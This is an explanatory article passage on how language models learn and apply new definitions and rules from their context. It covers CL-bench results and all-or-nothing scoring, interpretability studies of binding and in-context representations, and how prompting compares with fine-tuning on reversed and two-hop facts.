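CL-bench covers a much wider range of rules than a programming manual or grammar book, which describes a single system, usually one that people have written about elsewhere. It has 500 contexts, each a document or set of documents containing new material, such as the laws and court precedents of a fictional country, the rules of a new game, or the manual for a new product. Dou and colleagues report that experts spent an average of about 20 hours on each context and its tasks.

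Experts also wrote 31,607 yes-or-no criteria for the 1,899 tasks, about 16.6 per task. GPT-5.1 judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer solves the task only if it meets all of them. About half of the tasks build on the standard solutions to earlier tasks in the same context.

The score of under 1% without the contexts shows that models need the document for nearly every task. It doesn't show that everything in the documents is new, because a model could meet most of the criteria from memory and still fail every task. One criterion, for example, requires the production budget of a *Star Wars* film.

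### A drone delivery

In one task, which Dou and colleagues present in simplified form, the model is given the documentation for software that controls delivery drones and must turn an operator's requests into pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. It may use only documented functions, and it must refuse unsafe requests and offer an alternative that follows the rules.

The operator wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with `force_launch_override()`. The documentation doesn't include that function, but it does include `Safety_request_airspace()`, which the law requires operators to use. To answer correctly, the model must refuse the override and give a workflow that requests airspace and specifies the right drone and sector.

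Gemini 3 Pro rejected the override because it was undocumented. But its alternative left out the airspace request and didn't fill in the drone or the sector. It met two of the four criteria, so it failed the task. The model handled the missing definition well but overlooked a rule that the operator hadn't mentioned.

### Which rules are harder

Dou and colleagues tested ten models, all with extended reasoning, and ran each task three times. GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. GPT-5.2, a newer model, solved only 18.1%.

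| Material in the context | Tasks | Average input | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | 663 | 8,300 tokens | 25.3% | 17.9% |
| Formal rules | 566 | 12,200 tokens | 23.7% | 17.3% |
| Procedures | 471 | 8,500 tokens | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| Data or a simulation | 199 | 16,700 tokens | 18.1% | 11.7% |

The first three rows have similar averages, but scores vary widely within each row. Among the formal rules, every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%, but most models solved less than 15% of those on mathematical formalisms. Familiarity with law doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-Max scored more than 25 points lower on tasks that ask for legal advice on a complicated situation than on the regulations. Dou and colleagues suggest that a regulation resembles a reference manual, in which a model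 can find the relevant provision and apply it. A mathematical task is more likely to require deriving consequences that the document doesn't state, as the question about 1,000,004 did for star-primes.

Scores in the last row vary by type of task, which complicates Dou and colleagues' interpretation that inferring rules from data is harder than applying stated rules. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%, both well above their overall scores. The low average comes from observational records, where GPT-5.1 scored 16.8%, and from simulated environments, where most models scored below 11%. Simulations may be hard because a model has to keep track of a changing situation, even if it knows the rules. This category also has the longest inputs.

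### Longer documents and more reasoning

In Dou and colleagues' results, models solved fewer tasks as the input grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5 declined most, by more than 20 points from the shortest group of inputs, labelled "0-15K", to the longest, labelled "120K+". These labels may be in characters, since the prompts average about 42,500 characters, or roughly four per token. They can't be in tokens, because the longest input has only 65,000. If they are in characters, the shortest group is under about 4,000 tokens and the longest over about 30,000, so the decline sets in at lengths far below what these models can accept.

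Length may not cause all of this, because longer documents probably have more rules and support harder tasks. When Xin and colleagues added the rest of a software project to the prompt without changing the theorem, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by eight points. Proofs are a different kind of task, but the comparison suggests that extra text by itself does some harm.

Agents may also need a rule long after they read it. Surge AI tests this with HANDBOOK.md, a set of 65 tasks in simulated companies, where an agent works with email, spreadsheets and calendars under a long policy document. For example, an expense over $5,000 needs a manager's approval in a particular channel. The handbooks have 20 to 124 pages, and the main finding is that agents do not follow them reliably (Notes by Lex, *LLM Agents Do Not Reliably Follow Company Policies*). An agent that breaks a policy may have missed it in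 the handbook, or may have found it but stopped taking it into account while working.

Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high improved its CL-bench score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2's scores stayed the same or fell on several kinds of task.

### The effect of all-or-nothing scoring

A score of 23.7% sounds as if GPT-5.1 misunderstood most of the documents, but strict scoring can produce a low figure from fairly good answers. Suppose a model has the same chance p of meeting each criterion, and that success on one criterion is independent of success on the others. It then solves a task with 16.6 criteria with probability p^16.6:

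| Chance of meeting each criterion | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 92% | 25% |
| 95% | 43% |
| 99% | 85% |

So a model that got 92% of the details right could score about the same as GPT-5.1.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 at medium effort met 76.0% of the criteria and solved 22.6% of the tasks. A task counts as solved only if the model meets all its criteria, so if failures were independent, the model would solve only about 1% of the tasks. It solves many more because its failures are concentrated in certain tasks. A model that misreads a central rule may fail many criteria on one task, yet meet them all on another whose document it understands. The number of criteria also varies, up to 114 for one task, and a short list is easier to satisfy completely.

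Zhong and colleagues say the failures are often near-misses. GPT-5.1 missed exactly one criterion on 281 tasks, about a fifth of its failures, and counting these as solved would raise its score to about 37%. The reported averages imply that it met about 64% of the criteria on the tasks it failed, so most failed answers had several things wrong with them.

The judge's mistakes also matter more under this scoring. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of criteria, independently, it would fail about 15% of perfect answers. In human checks of 100 answers, the judge was more than 90% accurate, so it could make errors at this rate, and even a perfect model might score well below 100%.

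Dou and colleagues also sorted the failures by type, and one answer could have several types of error. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3% ignored something in the context, 61.5% misused something, and 35.3% had a format error. Across the ten models, the share with format errors ranged from 33.0% to 45.8%. A model can understand a rule system and still fail the whole task by presenting its answer in the wrong form. However, many of the answers with format errors must have had other errors too. Correcting the format would rescue fewer than a third of them only if a large share had other errors, and that share can't be determined from the published figures.

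Models with higher overall scores tended to ignore less of the context, but they applied it incorrectly about as often as lower-scoring models did.

### Rules that the question doesn't mention

Many criteria concern how the model must answer. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a long document about monitoring a stream of events, followed by a short request to log any anomalies. The model must find the anomalous event, but the document also requires the exact flag `Sequence_Gap_Warning` for a skipped event number. An answer that finds the gap but labels it "missing_id" is wrong.

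They call requirements like the flag "specifications" and the facts an answer must state "content". GPT-5.1 and a simple rule-based program each classified the criteria, and a label counted only when the two agreed. Specifications made up 55.4% of the criteria and content 22.6%, with the rest ambiguous. The specifications go well beyond formatting and include required checks, forbidden actions and the order of steps.

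Of the criteria classed as specifications, 95.5% could be traced to the task or its context, 0.4% could not, and the rest were too brief to judge. This is good evidence that the benchmark seldom penalises models for breaking rules they weren't given. But a model could infer only 23.3% of the specifications from the user's question alone. For the rest, it must notice a rule elsewhere in the document, such as the airspace request in the drone task.

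Zhong and colleagues conclude that finding these rules is a key bottleneck. But GPT-5.1 met 76.7% of the specification criteria and 73.4% of the content criteria, so the specification criteria were, if anything, slightly easier to meet. They account for so many failures largely because there are so many specification criteria.

### Listing the rules before answering

Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods for improving the answers, including searching the document for relevant passages, summarising it, and having the model criticise its own draft. The methods scored between 19.0% and 23.3%. Giving GPT-5.1 the whole document scored 22.6%, and ten of the twelve methods did worse. The scores are all multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests that they come from a sample of 300 tasks, although the paper describes them as results on the full benchmark. With 300 tasks,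 a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance, but none of the methods showed a substantial gain.

Search that selects passages resembling the question can worsen results because it may miss rules the model needs. For example, a rule about how to log an event may have little in common with a request to find anomalies.

The paper's own method has four steps. The model lists the requirements in the document, answers with the list in view, checks the answer against the list, and fixes any errors. This raised GPT-5.1's score by 5.6 points, from 22.6% to 28.1%. Gemini 3 Pro gained 6.2 points and Qwen3.5-27B gained 5.3.

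Variations on the method show where the gain comes from:

| What GPT-5.1 did | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Answered directly | 22.6% |
| Criticised its answer without a list | 22.7% |
| Answered first, then made a list and used it for repairs | 23.7% |
| Made a list, then answered | 26.1% |
| Used a list from a different task | 19.8% |
| Used all four steps | 28.1% |

Making the list before answering provides most of the benefit. The full method generates nearly five times as many tokens as a direct answer. It also gives the model ten example lists from other tasks, which may teach it what CL-bench's criteria tend to look like. Without those examples, the four steps scored 26.7%, so about four points of the gain don't depend on them.

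Even with a list, GPT-5.1 often broke the rules. Zhong and colleagues report that its list covered 83% of the criteria it still failed, and infer that the remaining problem is mostly in carrying out rules it has already found. But the 83% includes partial matches. Their other figures imply that the list fully covered only about 37% of the failed criteria and partly covered another 46%, so some of the failures may have come from vague or incomplete entries.

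### Scores since February 2026

Developers can submit graded results through Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench family*, the benchmark's official page, and the team checks them before updating the leaderboard. The research group Epoch AI also charts these results. On 24 May 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.4 as the new leader with 27.9%, ahead of GPT-5.1's 23.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 20.8%, compared with 15.8% for Gemini 3 Pro in the original tests.

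GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.1 is smaller than the gain that GPT-5.1 got from listing the rules first. Researchers have also tested recursive model calls on CL-bench, but nobody seems to have published scores for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. GPT-5.4 did far better in Brainfuck once it could run code, so its score from a single answer may be a poor guide to what an agent could do with the same documents.

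## How a model connects a new name to its meaning internally

A definition in a long document helps only if the model connects later uses of the name to that definition. Researchers can study this connection in models whose internals they can inspect. Such a model splits text into tokens and computes a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, for each one. It then revises these vectors, called hidden states, layer by layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers.

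Attention heads move information only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how two kinds of head can continue a repeated pattern such as A B C A B. A previous-token head adds information about each token to the vector of the next one, so the vector for C records that B came before it. At the second B, an induction head finds that record and raises the probability of C, regardless of what the letters mean.

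### Marking a name and its attribute as a pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models prompts stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer, a model has to keep the two pairs apart, which is known as binding. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds matching tags, or "binding IDs", to the vectors of a name and its country:

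vector for a country in pair k = f(country) + b(k)

Here f depends only on the country, and b, the tag, depends only on the pair. The vector for a name has the same form. When the question is about Bob, the model looks up the country whose tag matches his.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many prompts. They then used this difference to swap the tags on the two countries inside a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights. The model placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and its accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. Swapping the tags on both names and countries made them match again, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same size instead had almost no effect.

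Tags from one topic can also work for another. In prompts with three pairs, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals, compared with 88% for the capitals' own tags and about 30% when the tags did not differ. So a model could probably tag an invented word the same way it tags Alice. But a definition is much longer than a country's name, and tags from a task with attributes several tokens long gave only 47%.

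These prompts had only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of twenty entries and found that models combine three ways of looking up an answer. A shorter example shows how they told them apart. One prompt reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. Another reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the hidden state at the end of the Ann prompt into the same place in the Tim prompt. The new answer depends on what that hidden state contained:

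| Content of the copied hidden state | Answer to the Tim prompt |
|---|---|
| The place in the list (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

An entry's place in the list almost completely determined the answer for the first and last entries, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. The place signal was vague there and often led to a neighbouring entry, while the other two signals were sharp. A formula with all three signals matched the answer probabilities of a small Gemma model with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula with place alone scored 0.44, worse than treating all entries as equally likely (0.50). The same broad pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights.

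If glossaries work like these lists, a model would look up the terms in the middle mainly by name, and distance could make that harder. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the entries, the signal from the name weakened. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the signal from an entry's place in the list nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first entry. This may partly explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo and StarCoder used new database terms better when the explanation came near the end of the prompt.

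Work from 2026 extends the account to entries with several attributes, such as a person's birthplace and current home. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) finds a part of the hidden state that works like a table, where moving to another cell changes the attribute the model predicts. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that models internally arrange stated facts by order of mention instead of by the meaning of the words. Training also affects how a model looks things up. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text relied on position, while versions also trained on images matched the content, which carries over better to longer prompts.

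### Letters that change meaning in every prompt

Binding lets a model retrieve a stated fact, but applying a definition often means working out a fact that wasn't stated. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in *In-Context Algebra*, using symbols with no fixed meaning. They trained a four-layer model from scratch on lists of facts such as "kb = i", meaning that k combined with b gives i. The facts come from finite groups. A group is a set with an operation that has an identity (as 2 is for ⊛), gives every element an inverse that undoes it, and produces the same result wherever the brackets go in a longer expression. Each list reassigned the letters to the elements, so the model could learn a letter's meaning only from the other facts in that list.

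The researchers wrote a simple program for each of five methods and counted the problems it could solve that the methods above it in the table could not. They then tested the model on problems built for each method.

| Method | Share of ordinary problems | Share of problems with no fact to copy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the same fact | 67.9% | – | 100% |
| Copy the reversed fact (ba for ab) | 12.1% | – | 98.0% |
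| Recognise the identity | 4.2% | 28.7% | 99.0% |
| Eliminate impossible answers | 2.7% | 39.1% | 97.0% |
| Chain facts together | 3.6% | 16.9% | 60.2% |

Nearly all the copying depended on one attention head. More than 97% of the time, it promoted whichever letter it attended to, even when that letter was wrong. This causes errors in groups where ab and ba differ.

The model also used general rules. If the list contains "dc = c", then d must be the identity, so dp = p. One head raised the probability of both letters in the question, and the copying head lowered the probability of d, the known identity, which left p. Another rule, elimination, works because m combined with two different elements must give two different results. Suppose a group has the elements k, m and t, and the list contains "mk = m" and "mm = t". Then mt can be neither m nor t, so it must be k.

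Chaining facts was much harder. From xg = f, gd = y and fd = z, it follows that xy = x(gd) = (xg)d = fd = z. The model solved only 60% of such problems, and this was the last skill it learned. It had to answer without writing out its reasoning, so this result is weak evidence about models that can.

Copying alone could solve about 80% of ordinary problems, but the model still averaged 87% accuracy on problems with no fact to copy. It was also nearly perfect on groups of eight elements that were not in its training data, so it had not just memorised particular groups. As expected, its accuracy collapsed on magmas, which are sets with an operation that need not follow any rules, because the known facts about an arbitrary magma don't determine the missing ones.

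The model learned the rules that groups obey during training, and the prompt supplied only the role of each letter. This resembles learning new names for a familiar kind of system, so it is weaker evidence that a model can learn a new kind of system from its prompt.

### Words on a hidden grid

A hidden state can also change to reflect a word's role in the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, give the example of a new product called "strawberry", whose hidden state should ideally stop representing the fruit. To test for such changes, they placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. The prompt listed the words visited by a random walk between neighbouring words. Llama 3.1 8B saw only this list and had to predict a valid next word.

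The researchers averaged each word's vectors over recent text and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With a long enough walk, the plot looked like the grid. They measured the match with the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is the sum of the squared distances between the vectors of each pair of neighbours, so it is low when neighbours have similar vectors.

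Suppose apple, bird and sand stand in a row and each word's vector is a single number. With the values 0, 1 and 2, the squared differences between neighbors add up to 1 + 1 = 2, while 0, 2 and 1 give 4 + 1 = 5. (The formula counts each pair twice, which doubles both results.) If all the words had identical vectors, the energy would be zero without the vectors reflecting the grid, but Llama's vectors stayed distinct.

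The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions.

They also arranged the days of the week in a ring in an unfamiliar order. The two main directions still showed the usual order of the week, and the new ring appeared only in the next two directions. Once the model had seen enough text, it still predicted valid steps. A word's new role can therefore exist alongside its old meaning, which may be why familiar meanings interfere with redefined words.

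In March 2026, Arditi offered a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. A model can predict a valid step by copying a word that followed the current one earlier in the prompt. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads in Llama cut accuracy from about 90% to 40%, and disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to 30%. Disabling 32 random heads left it at about 85%.

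Copying may also produce the grid as a by-product. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so a previous-token head mixes each word's vector with that of a neighbour. Taking 16 random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors was enough to make a grid appear in the plot. Removing Llama's main previous-token heads made its grid lose its shape, but removing the induction heads did not. However, copying doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after a long walk.

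Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that models copy from the prompt and infer its structure at the same time. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring, and found both layouts in separate parts of Llama's hidden states. They also inserted a hidden state from a grid prompt into a ring prompt. In late layers, this shifted the predictions towards grid neighbours, even for pairs that had never appeared in the ring prompt. But those pairs had probably appeared in the grid prompt, so the inserted state may already have contained a prediction the model made by copying. Adding a single average "grid minus ring" direction is a better test, because one direction can't hold a separate prediction for every word. This produced about 45% of the full shift, but had much less effect on pairs missing from the prompt.

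*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence of inference. Each place on its grid had four words assigned to it, and each time the walk visited a place, the prompt showed one of its four words at random. The model favoured correct neighbours even when the two words had never appeared next to each other, which it could not have done by copying pairs from the walk.

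### Representations that the model cannot use

If a model has learned the grid, it should be able to use it for other tasks. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. The paper calls a representation "inert" if it is present in the hidden states but does not affect the response.

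Their delayed-prediction test asked models to continue a walk. The models reliably gave a valid next word when the walk was already part of their own reply and they could continue it directly. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer, and a longer walk didn't help. Yet the models' hidden states reflected the layout about equally well in both cases, and if anything slightly better when the models struggled.

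Copying could explain this result. An induction head looks up what followed the current token earlier in the prompt. After the delay, the current token is a formatting marker instead of a word on the grid, so this lookup gives no useful answer.

In the rule-mapping test, the prompt continued with pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "move two places down", and the model had to complete a new pair. On the four-by-four grid, models got about 40% right when the rule was one or two steps down, which is little better than guessing. For the one-step rule, naming a random neighbour scores 33.3%. For the two-step rule, the prompt included six of the eight possible pairs, which use 12 of the 16 words. That leaves four words, one of which is in the question, so picking one of the other three at random would also score 33.3%.

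Lepori and colleagues then described the grid by listing each word's coordinates. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the four-by-four grid. The models could often work out the rule from the examples, so their main difficulty was using the layout they had inferred. Their hidden states support this, since those for the same words reflected the grid less well in the example pairs than in the walk.

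Frontier reasoning models did better on some tasks. Lepori and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 with walks of 1,500 words for the grids and 1,500 pairs of neighbours for the lines. Some did fairly well on lines with rules of one or two steps, but accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt described the grid, both Gemini models scored close to 100%. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size. Telling the models the grid's size improved their rule-mapping scores but did not remove all the errors.

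Limiting written reasoning to 128 tokens often worsened Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance, but turning it off sometimes improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's considerably. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Finding a new concept in a model's hidden states therefore does not show that the model can apply it. But the models in these tests had to infer the grid from data, whereas a definition states the rule in words. Models did much better when given an explicit list of coordinates, which is closer to a definition, so they may have less trouble using a new meaning when the prompt states it outright.

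### Renamed actions and written reasoning

Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version of a puzzle about stacking blocks, is a better guide to how models use stated definitions because its prompt gives the rules in words. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces a prompt in which picking up a block is called "Attack". The conditions for this action include "Province object" and "Planet object", and its effects include making "Pain object" true.

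In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 300 of these puzzles. QwQ-32B, a model that writes long reasoning, solved 96% with the ordinary names and 35% with one set of new names. GPT-4.1's score fell from 92% to 18%. Across 15 sets of names, QwQ's score ranged from 5% to 47%, and was lowest when the new names suggested opposite actions or another coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting. When the names were random strings, QwQ recognised the original puzzle from its training, so the researchers left that set out of their analysis of hidden states.

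As QwQ reasoned, its vectors for the same action under different names grew more similar, until the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. To test whether this helped, the researchers took the later vectors from successful solutions and added them early in QwQ's reasoning on other puzzles. Accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points for some sets of names, but by less on average. Vectors averaged over all the sets worked best, which suggests that they represented the action more than its name. Adding random vectors in early layers also helped, perhaps by weakening the words' usual meanings, so the gains in later layers are better evidence that the refined vectors were useful.

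This refinement doesn't seem to require special training in reasoning. When QwQ's base model processed the same written reasoning, its vectors changed in almost the same way. The reasoning model has the advantage of producing the long text in which these changes happen. But adding the refined vectors to the base model didn't noticeably improve its performance. Kharlapenko and colleagues think this is because the base model can't handle such long texts.

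## Stating a definition in the prompt compared with fine-tuning on it

A definition in the prompt affects a model's hidden states only while it remains in the prompt. Fine-tuning stores the definition in the weights, so the model can use it in every later call without being given it again. However, most of the evidence suggests that on questions that need some inference, models use a definition more flexibly after reading it once in the prompt than after training on it.

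### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. Each set had 30 facts, each in 30 wordings. The researchers then gave the model one half of a fact and asked for the other. They also tried the reverse question on a model without this training, with the sentence in its prompt. These are the results for the largest GPT-3:

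| Order of the sentence | Trained, same order | Trained, reverse order | In the prompt, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

Given a description, the trained model assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. Larger models, more paraphrases and extra training on other facts in both orders did not help. Berglund and colleagues suggest that learning to predict a description from a name changes what the model stores about the name, without requiring it to find the name from the description.

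The last column comes from an easy test. The prompt contained only the relevant sentence and three worked examples of reversal, so the model just had to copy the right words.

Most uses of a definition require the model to go from the name to the meaning, which training on "A star-prime is ..." should support. The model has to go from the meaning to the name when a problem describes a number without calling it a star-prime and the solution depends on recognising that a theorem about star-primes applies.

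Word order also affected how often models followed instructions they had been trained on. Llama models trained on instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer" followed over 80% of them when the question came up. When the same instructions had the form "Answer with this when you see this question", the models followed less than 7%.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found the same weakness with definitions. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements that define a random string as an alias for a famous person, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Separate training documents contained questions about the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living. The model answered new questions about an alias better if it had also trained on a correct definition, so it had combined information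 from different documents. But when the definitions put the person before the alias, the model did very poorly at identifying whom an alias stood for.

The model even learned which definitions to rely on. During training, one random tag marked definitions that agreed with the answers to the questions, and another marked definitions that contradicted them. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions without any questions. It answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions carried the reliable tag. The effect was small. Also, an alias for Cleopatra is a new name for someone the model had already learned about, much as "plest" is a new name for "fear".

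A trained fact can also be hard to retrieve for reasons other than direction. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) trained models on sentences like "The capital of X is Y". Without changing the sentences, it shifted the models' hidden states during training towards those that another form of request produces. This strongly affected whether the models could later complete "The capital of X:", a form not used in the shift. A prompt avoids this difficulty because the definition is available to the model however the question is worded.

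### The same documents in training and in the prompt

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods more closely by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either as fine-tuning data or in its prompt. They scored the model by the probability it gave to each possible answer, and it could not write out its reasoning in either case.

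The experiments used Berglund and colleagues' celebrity dataset and three new datasets with made-up words. One new dataset had 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", which the model had to reverse. Another had 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp.

The richest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. Its facts followed the structure of the real world but used invented nouns, verbs and adjectives. For example, "gruds" were dogs, "abmes" were mammals, and "rony" meant warm-blooded. A model that learned that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony should be able to conclude that gruds are rony.

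| Material and question | After fine-tuning | With the material in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities: name from description | Near 0% | Nearly perfect |
| Single comparisons: reverse | Worse | Somewhat better |
| Pairs of premises: conclusion | A little above chance | Much better |
| Categories: reversals and conclusions | Above chance | Clearly better |
| Categories with only one stated fact | Poor | Hardly better |

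The near-zero score in the first row is worse than guessing among four names. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model always chose a name it had learned to produce in training, while the correct names had appeared only at the start of sentences. The score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to reverse the fact.

The prompt's smaller advantage in the second row may come from the invented words. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model did much worse with the dataset in its prompt. Long prompts full of unfamiliar strings seem hard to use, whereas repeated training may make the strings more familiar.

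Fine-tuning did better on reversals in the category dataset than in the celebrity dataset, because other facts often supported the reversed one. For example, having learned that eagles have wings helps a model work out from "birds include eagles" that eagles are birds. A textbook definition comes with related facts like this, which a definition in an isolated sentence lacks.

For the categories in the last row, the only stated fact was which larger category each belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else. Prompting may have been at a disadvantage here. On the largest datasets, the researchers put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts confused the model, and relied on repetition across the documents to cover what was missing. The size of this dataset suggests they did the same here, in which case some prompts may have lacked the one fact needed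 to answer the question.

Prompting did not work better than fine-tuning for every model either. On some kinds of question, including those that required combining two facts, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them.

### Adding the consequences to the training data

A model that draws good inferences from a prompt can generate training data from them. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also gave it the whole dataset and asked for everything that followed from each document combined with the others. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original documents and the generated text.

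This removed most of the disadvantage of fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model had nearly perfect accuracy on the celebrity examples and often did better than prompting on the category dataset. It even improved on rephrased versions of facts that the documents had stated directly. Related methods train a model's weights to reproduce the effect of a prompt.

The improvement didn't carry over to new material, though. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) repeated the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and added a second set of categories, training the model on that set's facts but not on their consequences. On those facts, the model trained on the first set's consequences did no better than one with ordinary fine-tuning. Chaudhry et al. think its earlier success on reversals probably came from additions to the training data that matched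 the test questions exactly.

So this method works by stating the conclusions in advance, and someone has to generate them again for each new definition. For star-primes, the additions would include the theorem that a star-prime is one more than a prime, if the model writing them found that theorem.

Other remedies for the reversal curse also train the model in the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined training methods that overcome the curse and found that they succeed only when the model has to predict the first item given the second.

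With enough data, a model may learn to reverse a relation as a general rule. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models trained on many consistent examples reached about 95% accuracy on symmetric and inverse relations between people they had not seen in training. Identifying grandfathers took more data. Accuracy stayed near zero with a dataset of size 50,000 and rose to 47.6% at 100,000. Berglund and colleagues included only 30 facts in both orders in their main experiment, which may be why their extra training had no effect.

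### Definitions that depend on each other

Star-twin is defined in terms of star-prime, which is defined in terms of ⊛. A model might learn each definition perfectly from separate documents and still fail to combine them. Researchers study a simple version of this problem with two-hop questions, which require using one fact to find the subject of another.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on facts about fictional people. One document might say that Russ's spouse is Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question asks for the city where Russ's spouse was born. To teach the models to combine two facts, the researchers included 450 such chains in training with their two-hop questions and answers. They tested the models on 243 other chains.

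The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and usually combined them correctly when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Making Llama store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, the order in which it would need them, didn't help.

Llama did better when only one of the facts was new. In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues trained it only on a fictional person's favourite programming language, such as Scala, and then asked who created that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. It could recall the language's creator in about 65% of cases, so it combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where it had both. By this measure, a trained definition should be easier to use if it relies on familiar concepts than if it relies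 on another new definition.

A possible explanation comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on made-up facts and on two-hop questions built from some of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been the second step of another training question, but it always failed if it had seen that fact only by itself.

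By the fifth layer, the model has usually found the middle item (Hay, in the earlier example), and the later layers must then look up the second fact. But when the model trains on a single fact, the early layers have already found the answer by this point, so the later layers only pass it on and never learn to look up that fact.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that both halves could look up the same facts. The model then succeeded on every kind of two-hop question. But the fix may not work under ordinary training. Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that experiments like this usually train a model to predict only the answer, while language models train on every token. When trained on every token, a model with shared layers answered almost no questions whose middle item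 had never appeared in a two-hop example. Zhang and Chen's own design did better at first, but its accuracy then declined.

Putting both facts needed for a two-hop question in the prompt helps, since the model doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B immediately answered some of Balesni and colleagues' two-hop questions when the prompt contained both facts among ten unrelated pairs. It also had some success after fine-tuning on documents that contained both facts.

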